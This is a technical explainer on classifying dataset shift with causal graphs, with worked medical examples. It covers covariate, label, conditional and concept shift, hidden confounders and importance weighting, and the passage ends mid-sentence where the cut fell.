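# Classifying dataset shift with structural causal models

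## Causal graphs and the meaning of a distribution shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data on which the model is later used. It eventually affects most models in use. A causal graph shows what causes what in the process that generates the data, so shifts can be classified by where in that process they arise. This classification is useful because a correction that works for one kind of shift can do nothing for another, or even make the predictions worse.

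A diagnostic model can overestimate risk when it moves to a clinic where the disease is rarer. One model from Heidelberg University Hospital estimates a man's risk of significant prostate cancer from his age, a rectal examination, the size of his prostate, an MRI score and his level of PSA, a blood marker. In *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men*, Radtke, Giganti and colleagues (2019) tested it on 160 later Heidelberg patients and 133 men at University College London Hospital. It ranked the men equally well in both places, with a 0.86 chance that a man with significant cancer scored higher than a man without it. But it overestimated the risks in London, where 29% of the men had significant cancer, compared with 46% in the training data.

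Radtke and colleagues describe a simple correction that subtracts the log odds of the old prevalence from the model's intercept and adds the log odds of the new one. With London's prevalence of 29%, an estimated risk of 50% falls to about 33%. They rightly add that this requires assumptions about the make-up of the population that might be critical. The correction is exact only if the model's predictors have the same distribution among ill men in both clinics, and the same is true for healthy men.

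The damage is larger for very rare diseases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. On data with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, 95% of its alarms are correct. With a hundred healthy people for every ill one, 15% of its alarms are correct. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest at that ratio for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus. Several of the eleven teams' systems separated ill from healthy people well overall, but for most of them the share of correct alarms was still low.

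### Why something must stay fixed

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the label it predicts. The source is the distribution of the training data, and the target is the distribution on which the model has to work. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, define dataset shift as a difference between the two joint distributions:

P_source(X, Y) ≠ P_target(X, Y)

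This is weak because it covers everything that could go wrong. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Someone who has labels only from the source cannot distinguish this target from an unchanged one, however many new photographs arrive. A classifier with 5% error on the unchanged target has 95% error on the flipped one. Averaged over the two targets, every classifier has 50% error, the same as random guessing. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls learning under unconstrained change "arguably pointless".

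So some part of the joint distribution has to stay fixed, and we have to assume which part. Even a sensible assumption may be too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem on the case where P(Y|X) is the same in source and target and a single classifier does well on both. Those two conditions do not guarantee that a learner can succeed. The source and target inputs must also be close, roughly in the sense that classifiers of the kind being used could not tell them apart. Otherwise, the learner may have seen P(Y|X) only on inputs unlike those in the target.

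### Mechanisms

Causal models offer a principled candidate for the fixed part. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. Here is one for smoking (A), lung cancer (C) and weight loss (W), with N for noise:

A = f_A(N_A)
C = f_C(A, N_C)
W = f_W(C, N_W)

Much of the model's content lies in what the equations leave out, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) point out in *External Validity* for a chain of the same shape. Leaving smoking out of the equation for weight loss assumes that smoking can affect weight only through cancer. This is medically doubtful, and writing the model down makes the assumption easy to question.

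To get the graph, draw a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: A → C → W. Since no route along the arrows leads back to its own start, this is a directed acyclic graph. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

P(A, C, W) = P(A) · P(C|A) · P(W|C)

Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, like smoking here, its mechanism is its marginal distribution.

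Probability theory alone does not single out this factorization. The product P(W) · P(C|W) · P(A|C) reproduces the same joint distribution exactly. What separates the two is how they behave when something changes. Suppose a smoking ban cuts the share of smokers from 50% to 20%, and that cancer strikes 10% of smokers and 1% of others, while 60% of people with cancer and 5% of people without it lose weight. (The numbers are invented.)

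| Factor | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal order* | | |
| Smokers | 50% | 20% |
| Cancer among smokers | 10% | 10% |
| Weight loss among people with cancer | 60% | 60% |
| *Reverse order* | | |
| Weight loss | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Cancer among people who lost weight | 41% | 26% |
| Smokers among people with cancer | 91% | 71% |

The shift changes only one factor of the joint distribution if we factor it in causal order, but changes every factor if we use the reverse order. A doctor who had learned to infer cancer from weight loss would overestimate the risk after the shift, much as the Heidelberg model did in London. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey makes the general point that a model ignoring the causal order can predict well as long as nothing changes, but that this success is no evidence that it will still predict well after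 a shift.

### Reading dependence off a graph

A graph also determines which variables can carry information about which others. Two arrows can meet at a middle node in only three ways.

In a chain such as smoking → cancer → weight loss, the first and last variables are dependent, but conditioning on the middle one removes the dependence. If the graph is right, then among people who all have cancer, smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to lose weight.

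In a fork, the middle node causes both ends. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, age influences both a person's language skills and how well a treatment works. Language skill then predicts the outcome without affecting it, but it doesn't help predict the outcome among people of the same age.

A collider is the reverse case, where both arrows point into the middle variable. Fixing that variable can make its two causes dependent even if they were independent before. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but if a witness reports that at least one coin shows tails and you then learn that the first shows heads, the second must be tails. Here the report is the middle variable, and the two tosses are its causes.

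The rule for larger graphs is d-separation. A path between two variables follows edges regardless of the direction of the arrows. A set of variables whose values are known blocks the path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on the path. A collider on the path also blocks it, unless the collider or anything downstream of it is in the set. If every path between the two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set, whatever the equations are.

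The clause about downstream variables is easy to forget. Add asbestos to the example as another cause of cancer, unrelated to smoking. Among people who have lost weight, smoking and asbestos exposure will usually be dependent, although weight loss is only an effect of their common effect. (Usually, because an open path permits dependence and does not guarantee it.)

### Conditioning and intervening

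In the table, 41% of people who lost weight before the ban have cancer. This is the conditional probability P(C | W = 1), which we get by counting cancer cases among the people with W = 1. The do-operator describes an intervention instead, such as a diet that makes everyone lose weight. To compute P(C | do(W = 1)), we replace the equation for W with W = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The equation for cancer does not contain W, so the cancer rate under the diet would be the ordinary 5.5%, not 41%.

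For smoking, the observed and interventional probabilities of cancer are both 10%, but only because the graph has no common cause of smoking and cancer. If the graph included one, such as occupation, the two probabilities would generally differ. Medicine relies on randomized trials because random assignment, as Castro and colleagues explain, removes the arrows from such common causes into the treatment.

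An intervention can change a variable's distribution without setting the variable to a constant. The smoking ban, for example, replaced the distribution of A and left the remaining equations in place. We can read a dataset shift the same way, as a difference between source and target that arose because someone or something intervened on a mechanism. Storkey's chapter treats shifts as interventional changes to variables that may be hidden.

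That reading is nearly as old as the field. Statisticians had worked on parts of the problem for decades (James Heckman proposed a correction for biased samples in 1974), but machine learning mostly took it up after a workshop at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December 2006. *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, by the organizers Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, limited the workshop's subject to cases where the inputs differ and P(Y|X) stays the same. Storkey gave a talk there called *When Training and Test Distributions are Different*, almost the same title as his later chapter in the MIT Press volume that grew out of the workshop. The volume appeared in 2009 and covered all kinds of shift. In his chapter, Storkey ties each of six kinds to its own causal model and darkens the nodes whose distributions may change.

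### Two ways to draw a difference

Later authors represent the change as a node in the graph. This domain indicator, D, is 0 for the source and 1 for the target, and has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism differs between them. D is only an index, so it doesn't need a probability distribution. An arrow from D permits a difference of any size, so a missing arrow is the stronger assumption, since it means the mechanism is the same in both domains. Pearl and Bareinboim note that in the extreme case, where D has an arrow into every variable, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

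For the prostate model, cancer raises PSA and is visible on the scan, so the arrows run from Y to those parts of X. If London differs only in having a lower prevalence of cancer, D has one arrow, into Y. The published figures suggest that D may also need an arrow into PSA. Lower prevalence should have reduced PSA levels, but the median was higher in London (7.6 ng/ml) than among the later Heidelberg patients (6.5 ng/ml). The difference is modest (p = 0.042) and may be due to chance. If it is real, correcting for prevalence alone is no longer exact.

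Misplacing D's arrows can waste a lot of effort. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Because the inputs are distributed differently there, the team gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, but performance hardly improves. The inputs differ because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. D therefore points into the measurement, so the remedy is to calibrate the monitors.

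The selection node S instead represents how cases get into the dataset. S is 1 for a case that is included and 0 for one that is left out, and arrows point to it from whatever influences inclusion. Castro and colleagues define the source in this situation as P(X, Y | S = 1) and the target as P(X, Y), the whole population. The disease and the scanner can be the same in both. Radtke and colleagues remark that prostate cancer is about equally common in Germany and Britain, and that academic hospitals may vary in the patients they see. On that account, the gap between 46% and 29% comes from referral, so S describes it better than D does.

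Other papers use these letters differently. Pearl and Bareinboim write S for nodes that play the role of D, one for each mechanism that may differ, and expressly leave biased sampling aside. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) also uses the letter s, but draws a single square node with arrows into all the shifted variables. Both call the result a selection diagram, so the direction of the arrows is a safer guide than the name. Arrows point out of the node if it represents a difference between domains and into it if it represents inclusion in the data.

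### One mechanism at a time

Classifying shifts with a causal graph is useful only if one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. This is an assumption about the world that no graph can prove. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) starts from the basic principle that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. It adds a bolder hypothesis, called sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

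The best argument for the principle is that violating it would take a coincidence. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), a child chooses where a ball starts on a track (X), and a light barrier measures its speed (Y). Replacing the child changes P(X), and moving the light barrier changes P(Y|X). Changing P(Y) while keeping P(X|Y) fixed would require altering both the child's habits and the measuring unit in amounts that happen to match, which is possible but unlikely.

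Mechanisms that involve people are less cleanly independent than those of light barriers. Castro and colleagues illustrate the principle of independence with a radiologist whose rule for referring patients with suspicious scans for biopsy does not depend on how common such scans are. But Jaspers and colleagues cite a well-established effect in visual search, in which observers miss a disproportionate share of targets when targets are rare. If this effect applies to radiologists, a fall in the frequency of suspicious scans also changes how they handle each one, so two mechanisms change together.

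The sparsity assumption has even weaker support, at least in medicine. Butler and colleagues hold that most shifts in healthcare involve several components at once. Theorists still assume sparsity explicitly. For example, *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability above zero and below one half, independently of the other mechanisms. Part of the disagreement may be over which variables are in the graph. If the distribution of a hidden common cause of X and Y changes, that is one change in the full graph, but someone who observes only X and Y can find that both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed.

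## How a graph shows which conditional distributions stay stable

Once the graph includes D and its arrows, it also shows which conditional distributions a model can carry over from source to target. Let Z be any set of variables that contains neither Y nor D. The rule is:

If Z d-separates D from Y, then P_source(Y|Z) = P_target(Y|Z).

P(Y|Z) is stable if Z blocks every path between D and Y, regardless of the equations or the size of the shift. If Z is empty, the rule applies to the marginal distribution P(Y).

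### Deriving and using the rule

D is only an index, but the derivation is easy if we give it a distribution. Imagine pooling the two domains, with a coin toss deciding for each case whether it comes from the source (D = 0) or the target (D = 1). D is then an ordinary variable without causes, and d-separation implies independence:

P(Y | Z, D) = P(Y | Z)

The right-hand side does not depend on D. The left-hand side must therefore have the same value for D = 0, where it is P_source(Y|Z), and for D = 1, where it is P_target(Y|Z). The coin's bias makes no difference. (The equality covers only values of Z that occur in both domains.)

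In the chain D → X → Y, the distribution of Y given X does not depend on D. The pooled distribution is P(D) · P(X|D) · P(Y|X). To condition on D and X, we divide by P(D) · P(X|D), which leaves P(Y|X).

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, call this observation trivial and trace it to older work, but its consequences are easy to miss. In their example, A, Y and B are blood measurements in mice, with A → Y → B. The target mice have received a drug that acts directly on A and B, so D has arrows into both. Conditioning on A blocks the path D → A → Y, and the path D → B ← Y is already blocked because B is a collider. P(Y|A) is therefore stable. Conditioning on B opens the second path, so P(Y|B) and P(Y|A, B) may both change in the target. Yet B is the better predictor in the source, because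 the link from A to Y is noisier than the link from Y to B. Someone who chose features by their accuracy on source data would choose B, and the errors in the target could be arbitrarily large. Methods that search for stable feature sets try to avoid such errors.

A changed mechanism between a feature and the label can also make the feature unreliable. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* for concept drift, their term for dataset shift over time. Take the chain smoking → cancer → weight loss with the invented numbers from before, and suppose a preventive drug halves the cancer rate among smokers from 10% to 5%, so D points into cancer. The probability of weight loss given cancer stays the same, because conditioning on cancer blocks the only path from D to weight loss, but the probability of weight loss given smoking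 falls from 10.5% to about 7.8%.

A stable conditional doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. Magliacane and colleagues write that, with unlimited data, a predictor built on a separating set Z has the same expected squared error in both domains. That is true if Y is equally hard to predict at every value of Z, or if the distribution of Z stays the same, but not in general. Suppose Z is a single binary variable, and Y is certain when Z = 0 but equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Z = 1. If the share of cases with Z = 1 rises from 10% to 50%, the best possible classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 25%, although P(Y|Z) has not changed.

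### Why the converse needs faithfulness

The rule works in one direction only. If Z leaves a path from D to Y open, P(Y|Z) may change, but it doesn't have to. An arrow from D only means that there may be a difference, and even when there are two differences, they can cancel each other out.

Suppose 20% of one hospital's surgical patients are old, and complications follow 30% of operations on old patients and 10% of operations on young ones. The overall complication rate is 14%. At a second hospital, 40% of the patients are old, but the care is better, with complication rates of 23% for old patients and 8% for young ones. The overall rate is again 14%, even though D has arrows into both age and complications and so has two open paths to complications.

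Assuming faithfulness excludes such cases. Faithfulness means that the distribution contains no independences except those that d-separation implies. The rule then holds in both directions, so an open path means that P(Y|Z) differs between source and target for at least some values of Z.

We have a good mathematical reason to treat exact cancellation as exceptional. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that faithfulness holds generically in acyclic graphs if all variables have finitely many values, or if they are linearly related and jointly Gaussian. Roughly, if we drew the model's parameters at random, they would cancel exactly with probability zero. But a hospital that adds staff as its patients get older, to hold its complication rate at 14%, produces the cancellation on purpose. Near-cancellation is also a practical problem, because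 we can't distinguish a small difference from none in a small sample.

A graph is still needed even if faithfulness holds. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* points out that no amount of source data alone can determine whether a set of features gives a stable prediction, since every source case has D = 0.

### Two variables and four shifts

If X and Y are the only variables and have no common cause, either X causes Y or Y causes X. In each case, either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism that produces the effect can change. The "changes" entries in this table assume faithfulness.

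| Graph | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → X → Y | changes | changes | stable | changes | covariate shift |
| X → Y ← D | stable | changes | changes | changes | concept shift |
| D → Y → X | changes | changes | changes | stable | label shift |
| Y → X ← D | changes | stable | changes | changes | conditional shift |

Each shift leaves exactly one of the four distributions stable, a different one each time. A model that predicts Y from X estimates P(Y|X), which stays stable only under covariate shift.

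No choice of Z can block a direct arrow from D to Y, which explains the entries for label shift and concept shift. Magliacane and colleagues assume that this arrow is missing, because otherwise predicting Y in the target seems generally impossible without further information. Under conditional shift, X is a collider between D and Y, so P(Y) is stable but P(Y|X) changes, and a model that uses X to predict Y has to condition on X.

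*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers will leave. Customers' activity depends on their demographics, so demographics are X and activity is Y. If activity shifts because more young people have signed up, only the mix of customers has changed and P(Y|X) is stable. But if the job that adds up the activity data fails and fills the records with blanks, recorded activity changes while demographics stay the same, so the mechanism, P(Y|X), has changed.

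An estimate of P(Y|X) can change even when the mechanism does not. Barboza and colleagues generated data from known graphs, changed only the distributions of variables without causes, and compared logistic regressions fitted before and after the change. The fitted conditionals differed, likely in part because logistic regression fits straight boundaries between classes, while the simulated classes could have curved ones. The best straight approximation then depends on where most of the inputs lie. Some graphs contained hidden variables, which can also change the true P(Y|X).

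### A disease test when the disease becomes rarer

Let Y be a disease and X the result of a test for it, so Y → X. The test is positive for 90% of ill people and for 20% of healthy people:

P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.9
P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2

In the source, half of the people tested are ill. In the target only 10% are. Nothing about the test has changed.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.50 | 0.10 |
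| Ill with a positive result | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Healthy with a positive result | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All positive results | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Ill among those who test positive | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The last line is P(Y=1 | X=1), the quantity a diagnostic model needs, and it falls from 0.45/0.55 to 0.09/0.27. Odds make it easier to see which part is stable. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in both domains, from 1 to 4.5 in the source and from 1/9 to 1/2 in the target. The correction for the prostate model likewise replaces only the starting odds.

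A model that gives every patient who tests positive an 82% risk of illness is well calibrated in the source, where 82% of those patients are ill. In the target the same model is badly wrong, and better training on the source would not help. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift.

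The size of a change in one conditional probability is also weak evidence of its cause. If the disease rate had fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, the share of ill people among positive results would have dropped from 82% to 69%. It would also have dropped to 69% if the disease rate had stayed at 1/2 and the test had started to flag 40% of healthy people instead of 20%. The first change is a label shift and the second a conditional shift. The negative results distinguish them here. In the source, 11% of people who test negative are ill. The label shift lowers this to 6%, and the conditional shift raises it to 14%. A clinic that followed up only its positive patients would miss the difference and might correct for the wrong shift.

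### A hidden common cause

All four rows of the table depend on X and Y having no common cause. Add one, U, which nobody has measured. Its arrows go to X and Y, and D has a single arrow, into X. Only the way X arises can change, just as in covariate shift, so it is tempting to conclude that P(Y|X) is stable. But conditioning on X opens a path:

D → X ← U → Y

Suppose U is a fair coin and Y always equals U. In the source, X equals U in 90% of cases, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9. In the target, X is a fair coin independent of U, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5. X no longer helps predict Y, although the mechanism that generates Y has not changed. Comparing P(X) and P(Y) across the domains would not reveal the shift, because X and Y each equal 1 half the time in both.

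The mechanism of Y in this example is the stable distribution P(Y|U), not P(Y|X). X was useful in the source only because it gave evidence about U, which it no longer does in the target.

This is why the distinction between observing and intervening matters for prediction. Intervening on X has no effect on Y here, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5 in both domains. Pearl and Bareinboim point out more generally that if two variables share a hidden cause, the conditional distribution of one given the other can differ between populations even when the causal effect is the same.

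Measuring U solves the problem in this case, because conditioning on U blocks the path again. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) applies this to a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospital departments differ in how they take and colour the images and in how many of their patients have pneumonia. If the model uses image style but not the department, a change in a department's imaging habits changes the relation between style and pneumonia. Adding the department as an input makes the model's conditional distribution stable under that change.

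Subbaswamy and colleagues also give a general criterion. They mark the arrows that can change, and call a conditional distribution stable if the label's own mechanism is stable and no open path from the features to the label contains a marked arrow. Read literally, this criterion does not detect changes in a cause of the label that is not among the features. For example, the smoking ban lowered the overall cancer rate from 5.5% to 2.8% without changing how smoking causes cancer. Predicting that rate uses no features, so there are no paths to check and the criterion classifies the rate as stable. Checking for open paths from D to the label does detect the change, because D → smoking → cancer is open.

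*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) shows that the distribution of Y given its observed causes can still be stable when a hidden variable also affects Y, provided that the hidden variable has no connection to the observed causes and its distribution stays the same. The hidden variable then acts like additional noise.

Fewer distributions stay stable if D points into U itself. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shift in the distribution of a hidden common cause can change P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all at once. The distribution of X and Y given U is stable, but someone who cannot observe U cannot use it. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severe cases, which are also less likely to recover. If the mix of severe and mild cases changes, so does the recovery rate among treated patients, even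 if the treatment works exactly as before at each level of severity. The treatment's average effect over all patients can change too, so even P(Y | do(X)) may be unstable.

Reddy and colleagues consider such common causes typical. If they are right, the four rows of the table describe special cases, and anyone who relies on one of them has to argue that no important common cause is missing.

### Shifts as soft interventions

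Fixing a variable's value with the do-operator is a hard intervention. Most dataset shifts are gentler. A new test kit still responds to the disease, only with different error rates. This is a soft intervention: it replaces a variable's mechanism but lets the variable depend on the same causes as before. Barboza and colleagues interpret most of their types of drift in this way. Their exception is a variable that gains or loses a cause, as when a new tax starts to influence demand for a product. (Drawing the arrow from tax to demand in both domains, with no effect in the source, brings this case under the stability rule as well.)

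Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, a paper on decision-making in partly observed environments, write a soft intervention on a variable X with finitely many values as a table of probabilities. The entry p_ij is the probability that the value x_i turns into x_j:

P_new(X = x_j | causes) = Σ_i p_ij · P_old(X = x_i | causes)

They prove that some intervention of this kind can turn any conditional distribution of X given its causes into any other. To do so, they discard the old value and draw a new one from the desired distribution, so that p_ij = P_new(X = x_j | causes) for every i. Since the desired distribution can depend on the causes, the table has to depend on them too. In the disease test, a single table for all patients would flip results at random regardless of whether the patient is ill. Such flipping cannot turn a test that flags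 90% of ill and 20% of healthy people into one that flags 95% and 10%.

Only the missing arrows from D restrict which shifts are possible. Calling a shift an intervention adds no restriction by itself, because any change in a mechanism counts as a soft intervention.

The observed distributions also don't always show which intervention took place. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, someone alters a fair coin, which then lands heads 75% of the time. This could be because half of the tails now become heads, or because all tails become heads and half of the heads become tails. The difference doesn't affect predictions for this coin, but it matters if someone alters another coin in the same way. A coin that used to land heads 90% of the time would now do so 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

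It can also be unclear which variable the intervention affected. As with the smoking ban, the wrong causal order makes one change look like several. The disease example needs one intervention if Y causes X, but two if X causes Y. To prefer the first explanation, we have to know that diseases cause test results or assume that few mechanisms change at a time.

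## Covariate shift and label shift, where only the cause changes

In two of the four cases for a pair of variables, only the distribution of the cause changes. This is covariate shift if X causes Y ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable) and label shift if Y causes X. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define each shift as possible only in that causal direction.

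Both shifts change only the distribution of the cause, but they have different effects on predicting Y from X. The best prediction for a given input stays the same under covariate shift, but under label shift it changes with the class frequencies.

Covariate shift cannot move the best boundary between classes, because the best classifier picks the likelier label at each value of X, and that choice depends only on P(Y|X), which stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with two bell-shaped classes, one of which moves towards the other in the target, and they show the best boundary moving as well. But if the boundary moves because one class has moved, both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) have changed, so the example is not covariate shift.

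### Weighting the source cases

We want a model with a low average loss in the target, but we have labels only from the source. Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on a case. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both domains, so we can multiply and divide by P_source(x):

E_target[ℓ] = Σ P_target(x) · P(y|x) · ℓ(x, y)
= Σ P_source(x) · P(y|x) · [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] · ℓ(x, y)
= E_source[w(X) · ℓ(X, Y)], where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

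The average target loss therefore equals a weighted average of source losses. Importance weighting trains on this weighted average, so an input twice as common in the target as in the source counts double. Computing the weights requires inputs from both domains but no target labels. A second classifier, trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, can estimate them. If its training data contains equal numbers of each, the odds it gives that an input x comes from the target estimate w(x).

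The derivation divides by P_source(x), so every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source (the support condition). The reverse isn't necessary, because source inputs that never occur in the target get a weight of zero.

Suppose a hospital fits a straight line by least squares to predict the risk of complications from a patient's age group, coded 0, 1 or 2. The target hospital treats no patients from the oldest group.

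| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| With complications | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| True risk | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Share of source | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of target | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk from unweighted line | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Risk from weighted line | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The unweighted line is off by 10 percentage points in every group. The weighted line is exactly right for the two groups the target hospital sees, but 40 points too low for the oldest patients, whom it never sees.

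Suppose that the training data had contained only groups 0 and 1, and that the target included the oldest patients. The support condition would fail. The fitted line would again put the oldest patients' risk at 40% instead of 80%, but reweighting could not correct the error because the source would contain no patients from that group.

### Whether covariate shift needs a correction

The weights help in this example because a straight line cannot match the three true risks. A model with a separate risk for each age group would gain nothing from the weights. Its estimate for group 0 is 20 complications among 100 patients, and doubling each patient's weight gives 40 out of 200, which is the same risk.

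Shimodaira (2000) named covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* and proved a general version of both results for large samples. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X), the optimal weight is the ratio P_target(x)/P_source(x). If the model is correctly specified, unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two, because unequal weights make an estimate noisier. A standard formula for this loss of information divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the 400 weighted patients in the example carry about as much information as 267 unweighted ones.

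Amos Storkey disputed the significance of this in his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. If a smoking ban changes other people's habits, a person who keeps smoking as before has the same risk of lung cancer as before. P(Y|X) has not changed, so a good model of it needs no correction. Storkey argues that weighting helps because it lets us use a too-simple model locally. The weighted line in the table, for example, describes the two younger groups but not the oldest. A model made of several local lines would fit everyone without weights, but it would need extra parameters that are never used on the target. Storkey therefore regards the gain as computational and sees no fundamental reason to model P(Y|X) differently after a covariate shift.

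Nobody in this dispute questions the theorems. Shimodaira agrees in the closing chapter of the same volume that a better model would remove the need for weights, but considers such models hard to find outside very simple applications. The models in Shimodaira's later field, reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA, are always considerably misspecified.

Masashi Sugiyama raises a problem in that chapter that Storkey's argument does not address, which is how to choose the model's complexity. People usually compare the errors of several candidates on held-out data. Some candidates will be too simple, and their unweighted error on source data is a biased estimate of their error on the target. In the example, the unweighted line would have the lower error on held-out source patients, because the weighted line fails badly for a quarter of them, but the weighted line is the better choice for the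 target hospital. So even someone who hopes to find a correct model may need weights to do so.

Weighting can still bring little practical gain. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighted and unweighted training performed similarly, and weighting was not always better. Gretton expects larger benefits for people who choose a simple model because they need to interpret it or have little data.

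Later theory has strengthened the case for training well-specified models without weights. Shimodaira had compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted versions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a broad class of well-specified parametric models, no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. They also proved that the weighted version is optimal in certain misspecified cases. They suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Flexible models can be misspecified too, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out, and Ge and colleagues cite a result on kernel methods, a flexible family, in which unweighted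 training is provably worse than the best available method.

Weighting can also waste data by correcting for shifts in inputs that don't affect the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which only one of many inputs affects the label and the predictor is a single constant. If the relevant input shifts, unweighted training leaves an error that more data can't remove. But each irrelevant input that shifts multiplies the weighted method's remaining error by about 1 + τ²/3, where τ, between −1 and 1, measures the size of that input's shift. Ten irrelevant inputs with τ = 0.9 make that error about eleven times as large.

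Their remedy is to learn a small set of features that keeps the information about the label, and to compute the weights from those features alone. This gave the highest accuracy of four variants on all six datasets they tried. Compared with no weights, weights computed from all the original inputs raised accuracy from 63% to 66% on a dataset of blood donors but lowered it from 85% to 82% on a synthetic one.

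### Weights in large neural networks

The derivation of importance weighting doesn't limit the model's size, but large networks can make the weights irrelevant. If a network can fit every training case perfectly, all the losses approach zero, and so does their weighted sum, whatever the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough training, the effect almost disappeared. The same happened when they flipped 5% of the training labels. Those networks had fitted the wrong labels too, so the weights can lose their effect even when a network has not learned the true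 P(Y|X). An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect. Removing training images of one class, instead of giving them less weight, clearly changed the predictions.

Those were class weights, which suit label shift, but the explanation also applies to weights on inputs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

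More recent work suggests that weights can still help if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could separate the two common digits after 40 training steps, but the two rare ones only after 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually reaches the same result, so the benefit is lost if training continues long enough.

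Weights also work when the adjustable part of the network is small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer. Their aim is equal error rates for a rare and a common class, which is not quite the same as adapting to a given target. The textbook weight for the rare class is r, the ratio of common to rare cases. For bell-shaped classes and squared loss, they derive a larger one:

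weight = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

where π is the share of rare cases and δ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining cases. If 20% of cases are rare and there are five cases per feature, the right weight is 7, not 4. With unlimited data δ goes to zero and the textbook weight is correct. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalize the two error rates.

Researchers are still developing weighting methods for whole networks. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the weights as training proceeds. They say this approach performs strongly on large datasets, and their main contribution is to reduce the computation it requires. Fixed weights, however, may have no effect on a large network trained to convergence, so their effect is worth checking.

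### Correcting predictions for new class frequencies

The correction for label shift, which the prostate model has already illustrated, follows from Bayes' rule. The rule gives the odds of Y = 1 for a given x as a product of two factors:

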